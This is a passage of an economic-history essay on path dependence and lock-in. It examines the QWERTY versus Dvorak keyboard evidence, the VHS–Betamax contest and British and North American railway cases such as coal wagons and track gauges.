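Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found "virtually no evidence" that QWERTY is inferior to Dvorak's layout. In 1996 they retold the argument for general readers in Reason's *Typing Errors* and described their search for the Navy study. They couldn't find it at the Library of Congress or the National Archives, but got a copy from Dvorak International. They suspected that most people who cited the study had never read it.

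The Navy retrained 14 typists on newly overhauled Dvorak machines for two hours a day. After 83 hours, their average speed rose from 32 to 56 words a minute, a gain of 75%. Another 18 typists started at 29 words a minute and gained 28% from further training on QWERTY. The Dvorak group began well below the Navy's standard of competence but scored 15 points above average for dexterity, so its members might have improved quickly on any keyboard. The report includes no dexterity scores for the QWERTY group and no explanation of how the Navy picked either group.

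The report also measured the two groups differently. It compared the Dvorak typists' first test with their last, but compared the average of the QWERTY typists' first four tests with the average of their last four, on the grounds that three people had scored zero at the beginning. Typists improve from test to test, so averaging raises the starting figure and lowers the final one. Liebowitz and Margolis calculated that the change to the starting figure alone cut the measured QWERTY gain by almost half.

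Dvorak, who owned the patent, was then a lieutenant commander and the Navy's leading expert on time-and-motion studies. According to Earle Strong, a Pennsylvania State University professor who later ran his own test, Dvorak conducted the experiment. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Galbraith and Kay, 2025), a study of the early typewriter makers' papers, adds that the Navy ordered several thousand Dvorak machines because of the report, but that the Treasury blocked the order.

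The claimed benefit is also implausibly large. Liebowitz and Margolis calculated that a ten-day payback would mean a return of about 2,200% a year, which they thought no employer with a big typing pool would pass up. David's point that trained staff can leave does not answer this, since an employer would recover the cost even from a typist who left after a month. Some of Dvorak's admirers no longer defend the study. *The Dvorak Keyboard*, an information page about the layout, concedes that the experiments were at best biased. But popular accounts still repeat the result, including the BBC's *How did the qwerty keyboard become so popular?*

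### Retraining against more practice

By the mid-1950s, the US government was considering Dvorak keyboards, and the General Services Administration commissioned Strong to test them. He retrained ten government typists on Dvorak for four hours a day. They needed well over 25 days to get back to their QWERTY speeds. Strong then gave them further training while ten QWERTY typists of matching skill practised on their usual keyboard. The QWERTY group improved faster. As Galbraith and Kay report, the Dvorak typists were also less accurate, and Strong advised the government against switching.

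Later trials of retraining, which Liebowitz and Margolis collected, came out closer to Strong's result than to the Navy's:

| Trial | Training on Dvorak | Speed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Navy, 1944 | 83 hours | 75% above a low starting speed |
| Strong, 1956 | Over 100 hours | Level with old QWERTY speed |
| Western Electric, 1973 | 104 hours | 2.6% above old QWERTY speed |
| Oregon State University, 1978 | 100 hours | Up to 97.6% of old QWERTY speed |

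Only the first two trials included a QWERTY group that also received training. Strong's was the better designed, but it had only ten people in each group. Interesting Thing of the Day's *The Dvorak keyboard layout* reports that Dvorak's supporters accuse Liebowitz and Margolis of leaving out relevant facts about Strong. Strong tested whether experienced QWERTY typists should switch. Their old habits may have slowed them on the new keyboard, so his result is a poor guide to how well a beginner would do.

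The evidence that beginners learn faster on Dvorak's keyboard is weak. Time reported that children at the University of Chicago's demonstration school learned twice as fast on it. But Dvorak and his co-authors had compared such pupils with students in ordinary high schools, who differed in age and ability, took different tests and had lessons of different lengths. Even in that comparison, the advantage seemed to shrink with training.

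Ergonomists have tried to compare the layouts themselves. *The Fable of the Keys* cites three studies that put Dvorak ahead by 2.3%, 5% and 6.2%, and Kay (2011) repeats these figures in *Separating Myth from Probability*. In *The Standard and Dvorak Keyboards Revisited*, West had eight experienced QWERTY typists type common pairs of letters on both keyboards and found Dvorak 4.0% faster. He described these as the first direct measurements of the same people on both. The sample was small, and typing pairs of letters differs from typing ordinary documents. The ergonomist Donald Norman, whom Puffert consulted, estimated Dvorak's advantage at about 10%.

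Typing records are less useful evidence, because exceptional people can be fast on either keyboard and far more people learn QWERTY. David noted that Dvorak typists had long held most of the records, while *Slow down, you move too fast* (His Story Is Bunk, 2013) cites Sean Wrona, who won a 2010 championship at 163 words a minute on QWERTY.

Most of these estimates suggest that Dvorak's layout is slightly better than QWERTY, but by much less than David believed in 1985. Liebowitz and Margolis treat a gap of a few percent as no clear advantage. Kay objected in a 2011 paper that firms normally compete over margins this small, so a keyboard that is 5% faster ought to win unless something prevents it.

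### How QWERTY won

*Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006) surveys research on switching costs and network effects. It separates two questions that the dispute had conflated: whether QWERTY passed a good market test when the industry settled on it, and whether society would gain by switching now. A layout could have won by luck and still be too expensive to replace.

In popular accounts, QWERTY's lucky break was a typing contest in Cincinnati on 25 July 1888. Frank McGurrin, a court stenographer who had memorised the Remington's QWERTY keyboard, beat Louis Taub, who hunted for each key on a Caligraph, a rival machine with a different layout. People supposedly credited the win to the keyboard rather than to McGurrin's technique.

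Liebowitz and Margolis searched the New York Times for 1888 and 1889 and found many other contests. McGurrin won one in New York that August with 95.8 words a minute, but May Orr managed 95.2 and M. Grant 93.8. In February 1889 the newspaper reported a demonstration in Brooklyn by two typists using the Caligraph, which had a different keyboard layout. Thomas Osborne kept up 142 words a minute for five minutes, and George McBride typed 129 words a minute blindfolded. McGurrin was therefore not the only touch typist, and people could touch-type on layouts other than QWERTY.

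Puffert, formerly David's research assistant, replies that this refutes the popular story but not David's own argument. For David, the contest mattered mainly because it showed that touch typing worked, at a time when schools and manuals taught it only for QWERTY. A few expert Caligraph typists do not undermine that argument if ordinary beginners could find lessons only for the Remington.

Liebowitz and Margolis argued that rival makers could have trained typists themselves. Most offices that bought a typewriter in the 1880s and 1890s had no typists yet, so a maker could have supplied both the machine and the operator. Manufacturers ran placement services for typists as late as 1923. But Puffert points out that Liebowitz and Margolis gave no evidence that makers offered such training while QWERTY was becoming dominant, whereas David showed that independent teachers were teaching QWERTY. Neither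 side established how many typists in the 1890s learned from manufacturers and how many from independent schools, which is probably the most useful figure for settling how QWERTY won.

The manufacturers' adoption of QWERTY is also ambiguous evidence. Liebowitz and Margolis infer that Hammond, Blickensderfer and other manufacturers adopted it because it was the best keyboard available, but these companies would also have adopted it if its main attraction had been the number of people who already knew it.

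This disagreement stems from different views of how markets work. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) recounts that Liebowitz and Margolis accused David of using a "sterile model of competition" that left out entrepreneurs, rental markets, guarantees and loss-leader pricing. Typewriter companies did have such tools, but Liebowitz and Margolis's case would be stronger if they had found a company that used them to promote a different layout and lost because typists disliked it.

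Farrell and Klemperer add that a market might choose well among the keyboards on sale but badly for the long run, because nobody had yet tried most of the possible layouts. Liebowitz and Margolis do not count that as a market failure.

### The bars that rarely met

Kay, an economist at the University of Strathclyde, tried to explain QWERTY's success from the mechanics of Sholes's machine. Its 44 typebars hung in a circle, and neighbouring bars were the most likely to jam. The numbers do not fit well with the common story that Sholes worked from a list of frequent letter pairs and moved their bars apart. Kooperberg (2015), in *QWERTY*, cites a 1949 count in which QWERTY used "close" typebars 26% of the time, against 22% for a random layout. Kay calculated that working from such a list would have achieved little more than scattering the letters at random.

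Kay proposed a different rule. Bars for numbers and punctuation could separate many of the letter bars, but some letters had to hang side by side, and he argued that Sholes gave those places to letters that seldom occur together. H and N are both common and were neighbours in the circle of bars, but few English words contain HN or NH. E and R often occur together and are neighbours on the keyboard, but the bar for a number hung between them. Kay tested an 1896 Remington and found that one bar in between was enough to deal with the jamming. If the 1949 count treated bars as "close" even when another hung between them, that may be why it looks so bad for QWERTY.

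To test the rule, Kay (2013), in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, counted how often typing Dickens's *A Tale of Two Cities* on that Remington would bring two neighbouring bars into play one after the other:

| Layout | Risky pairs in the novel | Roughly one every |
|---|---|---|
| QWERTY | 158 | 860 words |
| Dvorak | 5,099 | 27 words |
| Alphabetical | 9,649 | 14 words |

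*QWERTY and the search for optimality* (Kay, 2013) reports a similar result for a book by Mark Twain, with 146 risky pairs for QWERTY and 2,358 for Dvorak. Kay argued that theoretical speed was of little use to a typist whose machine kept jamming, and he set out his case in a journal article titled "Rerun the tape of history and QWERTY always wins".

The journal published replies. Arthur's reply, quoted in His Story Is Bunk's *In the Church of Path Dependence* (2013), treats QWERTY as a rallying point for a larger dispute. He thought the right question was "whether economic markets can lock in to inferior outcomes", which cannot be settled by studying one keyboard. Margolis welcomed Kay's method and suggested trying it on French and German. Kay did, and found that the local variants suited their languages. German typewriters swap Y and Z, for example, and French ones swap W with Z and Q with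 A. He concluded that no other member of the QWERTY family would have done better in those countries.

Kay's counts are good evidence that somebody designed QWERTY with care, so Sholes probably didn't just stumble on a poor layout. They are weaker evidence about why it won. Dvorak designed his keyboard for the machines of the 1930s and didn't need to account for Sholes's circle of typebars. Important rivals in the 1890s included the Hammond and the Blickensderfer, which had no typebars to jam. Kay can explain why Remington kept QWERTY on its own machines, but the makers of jam-free machines must have adopted it for another reason, probably the supply of trained typists.

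Kay had earlier drawn nearly the opposite lesson from the same kind of calculation. In a 2011 paper, he called QWERTY close to the best possible solution to "a serious but transient problem" and took this as strong support for David and Arthur. Kay's reading seems better, because if people still use a layout long after the problem it solved has gone, its history matters, however clever the original solution was.

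Galbraith and Kay examined about 600 letters, accounts, patent papers and legal documents from Densmore's collection in the Milwaukee Public Museum to find out what the inventors had been thinking. They found only a few minor references to the layout. In November 1872, Densmore wrote that he was getting used to a new keyboard, though he had to "unlearn as well as learn". He thought the change made little difference, but that it was better to have all the machines alike. In letters from 1877, the partners were still discussing extra rows and keys that would have altered the layout.

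Neither man explains the rule about rare pairs in the letters. Galbraith and Kay think the partners kept it secret because they could not patent a principle, and a patent on the layout would have revealed it to competitors. This is possible, but the partners might also have written little about the layout because they saw it as one small repair among many.

The same paper weakens the claim that QWERTY would win every time. Galbraith and Kay found that Sholes could have made several exchanges, such as V for J, without causing more jams. They measured how often the ten most common letter pairs and five most common triples alternate between hands on QWERTY and on ten such alternatives. QWERTY did at least as well as each alternative, and it beat Dvorak. A trained typist's hands alternate throughout THE and AND on QWERTY, while Dvorak puts T and H under the same hand, and N and D too. But fifteen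 combinations are a small sample of English. Sholes might have settled on another layout that jammed just as rarely, and that layout would now be the standard.

### Whether anyone should switch

Digitopoly's *Vox gets QWERTY wrong* (2017) argues that accounts of QWERTY's origins do not explain why it survives now that typewriters and typing schools are gone. Hardly anyone has switched from QWERTY, even though users can rearrange most computer keyboards with software and the American National Standards Institute made Dvorak's layout an alternative standard in 1982.

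People who already type well would probably gain little from switching. Suppose that retraining takes 100 hours, during which a typist does no useful work, and then makes her 4% faster. She must type for 2,500 hours to make up the lost time. In a 2,000-hour working year, that would take about 15 months if she typed all day, but more than six years if she typed for a fifth of her working hours. Strong's results suggest that another 100 hours of QWERTY practice would have made her faster too. Puffert, who sides with David on much else, accepts that switching appears not to be worthwhile, in which case these typists' continued use of QWERTY is not a remediable inefficiency.

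Puffert also thinks Liebowitz and Margolis made too much of David's phrase "wrong system", which takes up less than a sentence of his paper. David never proposed a remedy, but he did call the system wrong and relied on the Navy study to show that a better one was available, so Liebowitz and Margolis were entitled to check that evidence.

Beginners have no QWERTY habits to unlearn, so their choices are more revealing. Farrell and Klemperer suppose that QWERTY is 5% slower and that a typist types for a fifth of her working time. Learning Dvorak would then be worth about 1% of her earnings. If beginners still choose QWERTY, the benefit of using the same keyboard as everyone else must be worth at least that much to them. This is surprising, because most people type on their own keyboard or their employer's. Farrell and Klemperer conclude that even network effects that are easy to dismiss can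 be powerful. But their inference assumes that beginners compare the layouts, and most people today probably learn QWERTY as children without choosing it.

They also distinguish two ways of switching. In a gradual switch, beginners would learn the new layout while everyone else kept the old one. Nobody would have to retrain, but people would lose some of the benefit of a common standard. In a coordinated switch, everyone would change together and keep that benefit, but all the existing typists would have to retrain, and most would object.

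In a 2005 post quoted in *In the Church of Path Dependence*, the economist Brad DeLong agreed with the sceptics that nobody knew which keyboard was better, but he saw this as a failure of the market. He argued that an efficient way of setting standards would have found out after more than a century, and that everyone could have used the information. This is a fair criticism, though if the true difference is around 4% and retraining is expensive, the information may be worth much less than he assumed.

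Dvorak's keyboard also had the kind of sponsor that the sceptics' argument relies on. Dvorak held the patent, wrote a book about the layout and had received at least $130,000 from the Carnegie Commission for Education for his studies. Time reported that most typewriter manufacturers could supply the keyboard but had sold only 1,000 machines with it. His failure suggests that the improvement was too small to cover the cost of persuading people to retrain. It could also mean that a professor could not afford to subsidise thousands of beginners until employers followed. The Navy might have been a big enough customer to solve that problem if the Treasury had not blocked its order.

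Newer research makes the choice of layout look less important. Galbraith and Kay cite a 2018 study in which Dhakal and colleagues analyzed 136 million keystrokes from 168,000 volunteers. Few volunteers used all ten fingers, and self-taught typists could be almost as fast as trained ones. The largest of the eight groups the researchers identified were slow, careful typists, who would gain little from a faster layout. Many fast typists now press one key before releasing the previous one, which would have jammed a typewriter. The researchers did not test whether the volunteers would type faster on Dvorak.

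### One run of history

QWERTY meets part of the standard that David later set for path dependence. Around 1890, buyers could choose among several workable layouts, and nobody was choosing for the industry as a whole. It is less clear whether each layout would have remained the standard once widely adopted. If teachers had adopted the Ideal keyboard first, it might have lasted, or typists might have gradually switched to QWERTY anyway. Business records from the 1890s could show what teachers taught and why manufacturers changed their keyboards, but not what would have happened if teachers had chosen differently, because the typewriter market developed only once.

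A single case also cannot show how often markets get locked in. David called his story "simply illustrative" and left that question open. He picked QWERTY because it looked like a mistake, so proving that it was one would not have shown that such mistakes are common. Liebowitz and Margolis wrote that the theory of lock-in to inferior technologies was apparently "in trouble" without QWERTY. The theory did lose its best-known example of a large, avoidable loss, but a general theory of markets should not have relied so heavily on one example.

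## The historical record on VHS and Betamax

After QWERTY, writers on lock-in most often cite the contest between two home video recorders, Sony's Betamax and JVC's VHS. In the popular version, Betamax was the better machine and VHS won because more people happened to own it. Historians know far more about this contest than about the typewriter, because it ended within 14 years and the companies counted the machines they made each year and later helped researchers reconstruct events.

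### From a shared design to two formats

*Strategic Maneuvering and Mass-Market Dynamics* (Cusumano, Mylonadis and Rosenbloom, 1992) gives the most detailed history. VHS and Betamax were similar because both were developed from Sony's U-Matic, a cassette recorder that sold well to schools but was too big and expensive for homes. In 1970 Sony, JVC and JVC's much larger parent company, Matsushita, had agreed to share their video patents and support the U-Matic. Sony had been considering a smaller machine but gave it up to reach the agreement, which made its engineers reluctant to compromise again.

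In September 1974 Sony proposed that the other two companies adopt its new home recorder. Sony was already preparing to manufacture the machine, so a partner would have had little chance to change the design. Neither company committed. Sony launched the Betamax in Japan in April 1975 for 229,800 yen, about $800. Hitachi asked for a licence that July, but Sony refused because it was still waiting for Matsushita. By December, Hitachi had chosen VHS.

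Liebowitz and Margolis, drawing on a book by James Lardner, describe a meeting in April 1976 at which the companies played the same programme on their machines. One of Sony's representatives called the VHS machine a copy of the Betamax. The machines differed mainly in their cassettes. Sony's was the size of a paperback, so that people could carry it easily, and held one hour of recording. JVC's was larger and held two hours, enough for most films. That summer, Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry suggested that JVC adopt the Betamax or that the companies negotiate a common standard, but they could not agree. JVC launched VHS in October 1976, 18 months after Sony launched Betamax.

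The American television maker RCA rejected the Betamax in 1974 because its one-hour recording time was too short. In March 1977 Sony brought out a two-hour model, which was incompatible with its one-hour machines. RCA now wanted a recorder that could record a whole football game, about three hours. Matsushita had a four-hour VHS machine working within six weeks. RCA began selling it that summer for $1,000, and Zenith, which sold Sony's recorders under its own name, cut its price to $996. Liebowitz and Margolis report that Zenith cut its price within a week, while Cusumano and colleagues report that it took more than two months.

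VHS overtook Beta, as people called Sony's format, the following year:

| Year | Beta machines made (millions) | VHS machines made (millions) | Beta's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 0.02 | – | 100% |
| 1976 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 61% |
| 1977 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 56% |
| 1978 | 0.59 | 0.88 | 40% |
| 1979 | 0.85 | 1.34 | 39% |
| 1980 | 1.49 | 2.92 | 34% |
| 1981 | 3.02 | 6.48 | 32% |
| 1982 | 3.72 | 9.42 | 28% |
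| 1983 | 4.57 | 13.65 | 25% |
| 1984 | 6.04 | 23.46 | 20% |
| 1985 | 3.39 | 40.98 | 8% |
| 1986 | 1.11 | 29.55 | 4% |
| 1987 | 0.67 | 39.77 | 2% |
| 1988 | 0.15 | 44.76 | 0.3% |

Until 1984, Beta's makers produced more machines every year, but VHS output grew faster. After that, Beta production collapsed. Liebowitz and Margolis put Beta's world share in 1983 at 12%, but this seems to be Sony's share alone. Zenith switched to VHS in 1984, and according to a teaching case from NYU Stern, Sony began making VHS recorders in 1988.

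### Arthur and the rental shops

Arthur used the contest as an example in *Positive Feedbacks in the Economy* (Scientific American, 1990). As Puffert summarises Arthur's account, video rental shops stocked more films in whichever format had more users, and new buyers chose the format with more films. Economists call this an *indirect network effect*. When a stranger buys a VHS recorder, existing VHS owners benefit only through the wider choice of tapes that follows.

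Arthur wrote that the two formats came out at about the same time, that luck and corporate manoeuvring shifted their market shares, and that increasing returns then tilted the market towards VHS. He added that if Beta was technically superior, as people claimed, the market had not arrived at the best outcome. Others have since stated Beta's technical superiority as fact, as IIASA's profile of Arthur does.

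Cusumano and colleagues found that the feedback Arthur described was real but came too late to explain why VHS took the lead. VHS was already outselling Beta in 1978, when few owners cared about recorded films. People mostly used their recorders to tape television programmes to watch later, and shops sold blank tapes for both formats. In the late 1970s, three-quarters of American owners bought no recorded tapes. Even in 1983, 40% never used them and only 8% called them important. Sales and rentals of recorded tapes then doubled every year until 1986.

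In the mid-1970s the companies that would support each format were about equally strong, with 26% of world colour television sales on the Beta side and 27% on the VHS side. VHS seems to have pulled ahead because Matsushita invested heavily in factories before the demand was there. By 1978 the VHS companies could make 126,000 machines a month and the Beta companies 65,000. Matsushita also charged RCA about $100 less per machine than Sony charged Zenith.

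Distributors' choices also reinforced one another. After RCA chose VHS, General Electric, Magnavox and other American brands followed in 1977 because they thought RCA's format would probably dominate the market. Puffert points out that the 1992 history does not explain why they expected one format to dominate when recorded tapes hardly mattered. Rosenbloom, who co-wrote it, told him that the companies had largely foreseen a market for recorded films. If so, expectations about that market were already influencing the contest.

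RCA helped VHS take the lead in recorded tapes. In 1978 it partnered with the film distributor Magnetic Video to give buyers two free recorded cassettes with each machine. Magnetic Video expanded its factory until it could copy 2.4 VHS tapes for every Beta tape. By 1980, according to one estimate, VHS accounted for 70% to 90% of American cassette dealers' revenue, so shops already favoured VHS when millions of households began renting films a few years later. Cusumano and colleagues think VHS would probably have won in the long run even without the rental shops, but that Beta might have survived as a second format. This is consistent with the production figures, which show that Beta still had a fifth of the market in 1984 and almost none four years later.

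### Playing time and picture quality

Liebowitz and Margolis think VHS won because it recorded for longer, which was what consumers wanted. VHS kept this advantage for as long as the contest was close. The longest recording times on sale at the end of each year were:

| | 1975 | 1976 | 1977 | 1978 | 1979 | 1982 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta | 1 hour | 1 hour | 2 hours | 3 hours | 4.5 hours | 5 hours |
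| VHS | – | 2 hours | 4 hours | 4 hours | 6 hours | 8 hours |

Puffert suggests that this advantage may have been temporary. Sony's cassettes could not hold a football game in 1977, but they could from late 1978, and by then Beta had lost the lead. Liebowitz replied in 2002 that the larger cassette was a permanent advantage. Running the tape more slowly allowed longer recordings on either format but made the picture worse. Since a VHS cassette held more tape, it could run faster than a Beta cassette for a recording of the same length, so even a household that taped only two-hour films could still benefit from the larger cassette.

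This is a good answer in principle, but buyers would have had to notice the difference, and product tests suggest that it was small. Liebowitz and Margolis cite a 1989 review by Klopfenstein, who found that Consumer Reports had compared the formats' picture quality four times, rating VHS better twice, Beta better once, and the two equal once. Technical experts also rejected the common belief that Beta's picture was better. These results are strong evidence against the popular story, but they also make it hard to believe that a better picture won VHS many customers. Playing time convincingly explains RCA's choice in 1977 and much of the lead that followed. It explains Beta's collapse after 1984 less well, because by then a Beta cassette could hold two films.

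Broadcasters, however, settled on a Beta-type format. Liebowitz and Margolis explain that its more complicated tape threading helped with editing and special effects, which hardly mattered to most households. Broadcasters and households rarely exchanged tapes, so each group could use the format that suited it. This split is evidence that buyers' needs influenced the result. The popularity of VHS in homes gave television stations little reason to buy it, so the network effect did not extend to them.

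Liebowitz and Margolis also point out that consumers in separate national markets made the same choice. In 1983 VHS had between 60% and 75% of sales in each of six large countries, including the United States, Japan and Britain. Beta's loss in all six would be stronger evidence against chance if the markets had been independent. The same few Japanese companies supplied all of them, so a shortage of Beta factories or partners would have hurt Sony everywhere.

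Their boldest argument is that the case demonstrates the opposite of lock-in. Sony had a head start, which they put at two years, and the market still moved quickly to the format consumers preferred. But Sony's lead was very small compared with the later market. At the end of 1977 there were about 620,000 Beta machines and 450,000 VHS machines in the world, together less than half a percent of the 240 million that manufacturers had made by the end of 1988. Few owners rented films then, and Sony's first models were already incompatible with its next ones. Buyers in 1978 had little reason to care which format was ahead, so they had hardly any lock-in to escape. A stronger test would have been a clearly better recorder released in 1986, when the rental shops were full of VHS tapes.

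### Estimating the network effect

Economists have tried to measure how much the network effect contributed. They need to distinguish buyers who chose VHS because many other people had it from those who chose it because it was cheaper or recorded for longer. Ohashi (2003), in *The Role of Network Effects in the US VCR Market, 1978–1986*, estimated indirect network effects in American sales and found that they played a significant part in the contest.

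Ohashi also estimated that if Sony had introduced its recorders aggressively at the start, Beta would probably have dominated the American market in 1985. Beta's actual share of world production that year was 8%. On this estimate, the feedback was strong enough that a different early strategy could have changed the winner, even with the same machines.

Park (2004), in *Quantitative Analysis of Network Externalities in Competing Technologies*, likewise found that network effects helped drive the market towards VHS. In the early 1980s, VHS's network advantage came mainly from its expected growth. Buyers apparently chose the format they expected to have more users later, which fits Rosenbloom's remark about the film market.

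These estimates deserve some caution. *Measuring Network Effects in a Dynamic Environment*, a later paper, notes that the most successful studies of network effects compare cases from about the same time, and that the work by Ohashi and Park leaves several issues open. In the video market, the number of VHS owners and the supply of films grew while recorders became cheaper and better, so the effects of these changes are hard to separate. By late 1984, Sony's cheapest new model cost 108,000 yen, less than half the price of the first Betamax. Ohashi's alternative history would also have required Sony to build many more machines, and in 1978 its factories could make 45,000 a month, while Matsushita's could make 100,000.

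Even so, Ohashi's result counts against Liebowitz and Margolis's claim that there is no evidence Beta's owners lost the contest through blunders or insufficient investment. So does a later statement by Akio Morita, Sony's president at the time, that it was a "mistake" that he and his chairman had not worked harder to bring other companies into a Beta "family". Liebowitz and Margolis reply that Sony did look for partners, and it signed up Toshiba, Sanyo and Zenith. But it had also turned Hitachi away when VHS was still a prototype.

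The result therefore depended partly on decisions that could have gone differently, as path dependence requires. But these decisions were not Arthur's small events, because both formats had sponsors who knew they were competing to set a standard. Cusumano and colleagues attribute the outcome mainly to the sponsors' deliberate choices. Chance may still have played a part through events the sponsors could not foresee. Most forecasters expected the market to level off, and slower growth might have given Sony time to recover.

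### Why a tipped market need not be an inferior one

A market *tips* when feedback among buyers drives nearly all of them to one product. The video market tipped, and increasing returns help explain why VHS ended up with almost the whole market when it might have had 70% or 80%. But its market share doesn't show whether it was the worse product, because buyers would also have abandoned Beta if VHS had been better or if the two had been equally good.

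Tipping can also be a benefit in itself. Suppose a rental shop has room for 1,000 cassettes, and half the households in town own VHS recorders while the other half own Betamax. If the shop divides its shelves equally, each household can choose from 500 films. If every household owns the same kind of recorder, they can all choose from 1,000. The town gains whichever format wins, and it could gain even if the winner is slightly worse.

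To show that a market tipped the wrong way, one has to compare what each product would have offered if everybody had bought it. VHS and Betamax seem likely to have offered nearly the same. Liebowitz and Margolis concede that staying with Beta, which could record for five hours by the early 1980s, might have done no great harm. Puffert, who defends path dependence, accepts that they refuted the claim that an inferior format won. At most, then, the victory of VHS is a case of first-degree path dependence, which involves no inefficiency.

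People who owned Beta recorders did lose when the market tipped to VHS, and they would have lost whether or not Beta was the better format. Manufacturers had made 26 million of the recorders by the end of 1988, including 6 million in 1984, and owners had fewer and fewer new films to rent.

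## Histories of railways, pesticides and nuclear reactors

A railway company or a farmer often cannot switch technologies alone, because their equipment works only in combination with what other people own, whereas a household with a Betamax could switch by buying one new machine. Reliance on AI would probably be more like the railway and farming cases, since an office arranges its staff, its software and its dealings with other firms around the systems it uses. Economic historians have studied several such cases, including Britain's coal wagons, the width of railway track, chemical pest control and the light-water nuclear reactor.

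### Britain's coal wagons

In 1915 the economist Thorstein Veblen complained about the "silly little bobtailed carriages" that carried coal on Britain's railways. American and German railways used much larger ones. Veblen thought Britain could not easily switch to larger wagons, because its terminals, tracks and shunting yards suited small ones. Puffert traces David's early ideas about path dependence to this complaint.

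Van Vleck (1997), in *Delivering Coal by Road and Rail in Britain*, defended Britain's small coal wagons. Moving coal by road from the station to the customer was expensive, and small wagons reduced the need for it. They also let coal users take small deliveries as needed instead of keeping large stocks. Larger wagons might have made the railway journey cheaper, but she argued that they would have raised other costs. Liebowitz and Margolis found her case convincing and cited the wagons as a supposedly backward technology that turned out to be efficient.

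The historian Peter Scott disagreed, first in *The efficiency of Britain's silly little bobtailed coal wagons* (1999) and later at greater length. He showed that few coal users benefited from small deliveries. The wagons' size was also only part of the problem. Many had antiquated brakes and lubrication and were in poor condition, and their ownership was scattered among collieries and other private firms. Scott estimated that large modern wagons under the railways' control, with suitable track and terminals, would have cut railway operating costs by about 56% and earned society a return of about 24% on the investment. For comparison, Puffert treats 4% as a reasonable real interest rate on safe railway bonds in the nineteenth century.

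The two historians' estimates differ largely because Van Vleck assumed that ownership and regulation would stay the same, while Scott let them change and attributed much of the saving to those changes. Both could be partly right, since small wagons may have been a sensible choice for railways that did not control the wagons they pulled, even if that division of ownership was very wasteful.

The division had once made sense too, because in the mid-nineteenth century it suited both the railways and the collieries for collieries to supply their own wagons. The government then made rules to protect the wagon owners from exploitation by the railways. By the early twentieth century, these rules required a railway either to haul even antiquated wagons at set rates or to pay their owners high compensation.

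Some invented figures show why this blocked a worthwhile change. Suppose an old wagon has £20 of useful service left and scrapping it would save the railway £30. The country would gain £10. But if the railway must pay the owner £40, it would lose £10 by scrapping the wagon, so it keeps the wagon. The £20 above the wagon's remaining value is a transfer from one firm to another and costs the country nothing, but the railway still has to pay it.

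A railway that replaced the coal wagons gradually would save little until it had replaced a large proportion of them. Scott (2001), in *Path dependence and Britain's "coal wagon problem"*, concluded that the interlocking equipment and institutions blocked gradual change and that compensation made it unattractive to change everything at once.

Parliament could have rewritten the rules, but it would have had to deal with the wagon owners. The small wagons survived until after the Second World War, more than thirty years after Veblen's complaint. They soon disappeared once the state had nationalised both the railways and the collieries, which put the two under a single owner.

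This is probably the best historical example of a costly arrangement that people knew about and did not fix. Whether the inefficiency was remediable depends on what changing the law earlier would have cost, which Scott did not estimate. Nationalisation does not settle the question, since the government took over both industries for reasons that went far beyond wagons. Still, the obstacle was property rights that the state had created and could alter. Puffert therefore attributes the delay to a failure of institutions as well as of the market.

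Scott (2006), in *Path dependence, fragmented property rights and the slow diffusion*, found a similar obstacle in British coal mining. Many landowners held the rights to the coal and collected royalties on it. Scott argued that this kept mining companies from concentrating their workings, and so from installing machinery that could haul coal in large quantities.

### How a mine's gauge spread

George Stephenson, who built the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, had done his early work on a small group of mining lines near Newcastle, where the rails were 4 feet 8 inches apart. Puffert (2001) recounts in *Path Dependence in Spatial Networks* that Stephenson kept this width for the new railway, which opened in 1830, adding only half an inch to give the wheels more room. His son later told a parliamentary commission that Stephenson had "adopted" the gauge rather than proposed it. His rivals for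 the contract wanted 5 feet 6 inches.

Foreign engineers visited the Liverpool and Manchester Railway and copied it, some more exactly than others. In 1829, three men from the Baltimore and Ohio Railroad visited England and widened their planned track to match. New York's railroad commissioners concluded from the same example only that the rails should be about five feet apart. In South Carolina, the engineer Allen insisted on exactly five feet. Invention & Technology's *One Gauge* suggests that an English-built locomotive may have disappointed him. Neighbouring lines had to match his track to connect with it, and by 1861 the South had more than 7,000 miles of five-foot track.

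Ohio's track gauge reportedly came from a single locomotive. *The Standardization of Track Gauge on North American Railways, 1830-1890* (Puffert, 2000) repeats earlier historians' account that the promoters of one early railway admired the whistle on a locomotive whose buyer had cancelled the order. They bought the locomotive and laid track to fit its wheels, which were 4 feet 10 inches apart, and most of the state's railways adopted the same gauge.

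Most railway engineers today would prefer a gauge somewhat wider than Stephenson's, but they think the gain would be small. Having several gauges cost much more. Where two gauges met, workers had to move the freight to another train or hoist each car and change its wheels. Some companies laid a third rail so that trains of both gauges could use the line, and one tried adjustable wheels, which did not work well. By the 1860s, eastern North America had nine regions, each with its own prevailing gauge. Puffert calculated how much of the continent's network a train could reach from an average starting point without meeting a different gauge:

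| 1850 | 1855 | 1860 | 1865 | 1870 | 1875 | 1880 | 1885 | 1890 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 17% | 18% | 18% | 42% | 55% | 65% | 68% | 90% |

Early builders rarely expected their lines to join a continental network, so they saw little reason to agree on a gauge. But in 1832, when railways were still new, an anonymous writer in the American Rail-road Journal predicted "an infinitude of vexations, transfers and delays" and suggested that two or three large states could prevent them by setting a standard in law. The railways and legislatures did not act on this warning.

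To find out how much early accidents could matter, Puffert simulated a continent of 256 railway lines on a grid. The engineer of each new line weighed a preference for broad or narrow gauge against the benefit of matching neighbouring lines. Once all the lines existed, a line could convert if the extra traffic from joining a larger network would cover the cost. With preferences evenly split, 79% of 1,600 runs ended with a single gauge. On average, about two-thirds of later lines adopted the first line's gauge. When Puffert repeated a run that had ended mostly in broad gauge, changing one line's preference very slightly, the whole continent ended up with narrow gauge.

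Puffert's simulated continent has no mountains or cities, so its percentages are not estimates for any real continent. But the simulation, unlike Arthur's model, explains how several standards can survive side by side, each secure in its own region. This can happen because a railway needs to match its neighbours more than it needs to match the majority.

### Who converted and who could not

The Netherlands and the German state of Baden both began with broad gauges and changed to standard gauge in the 1850s. The Dutch were losing trade to Belgium, whose railways connected directly with Germany's, and they converted when Prussia showed interest in a link to Amsterdam and Rotterdam. Both had strong reasons to change while their networks were still small.

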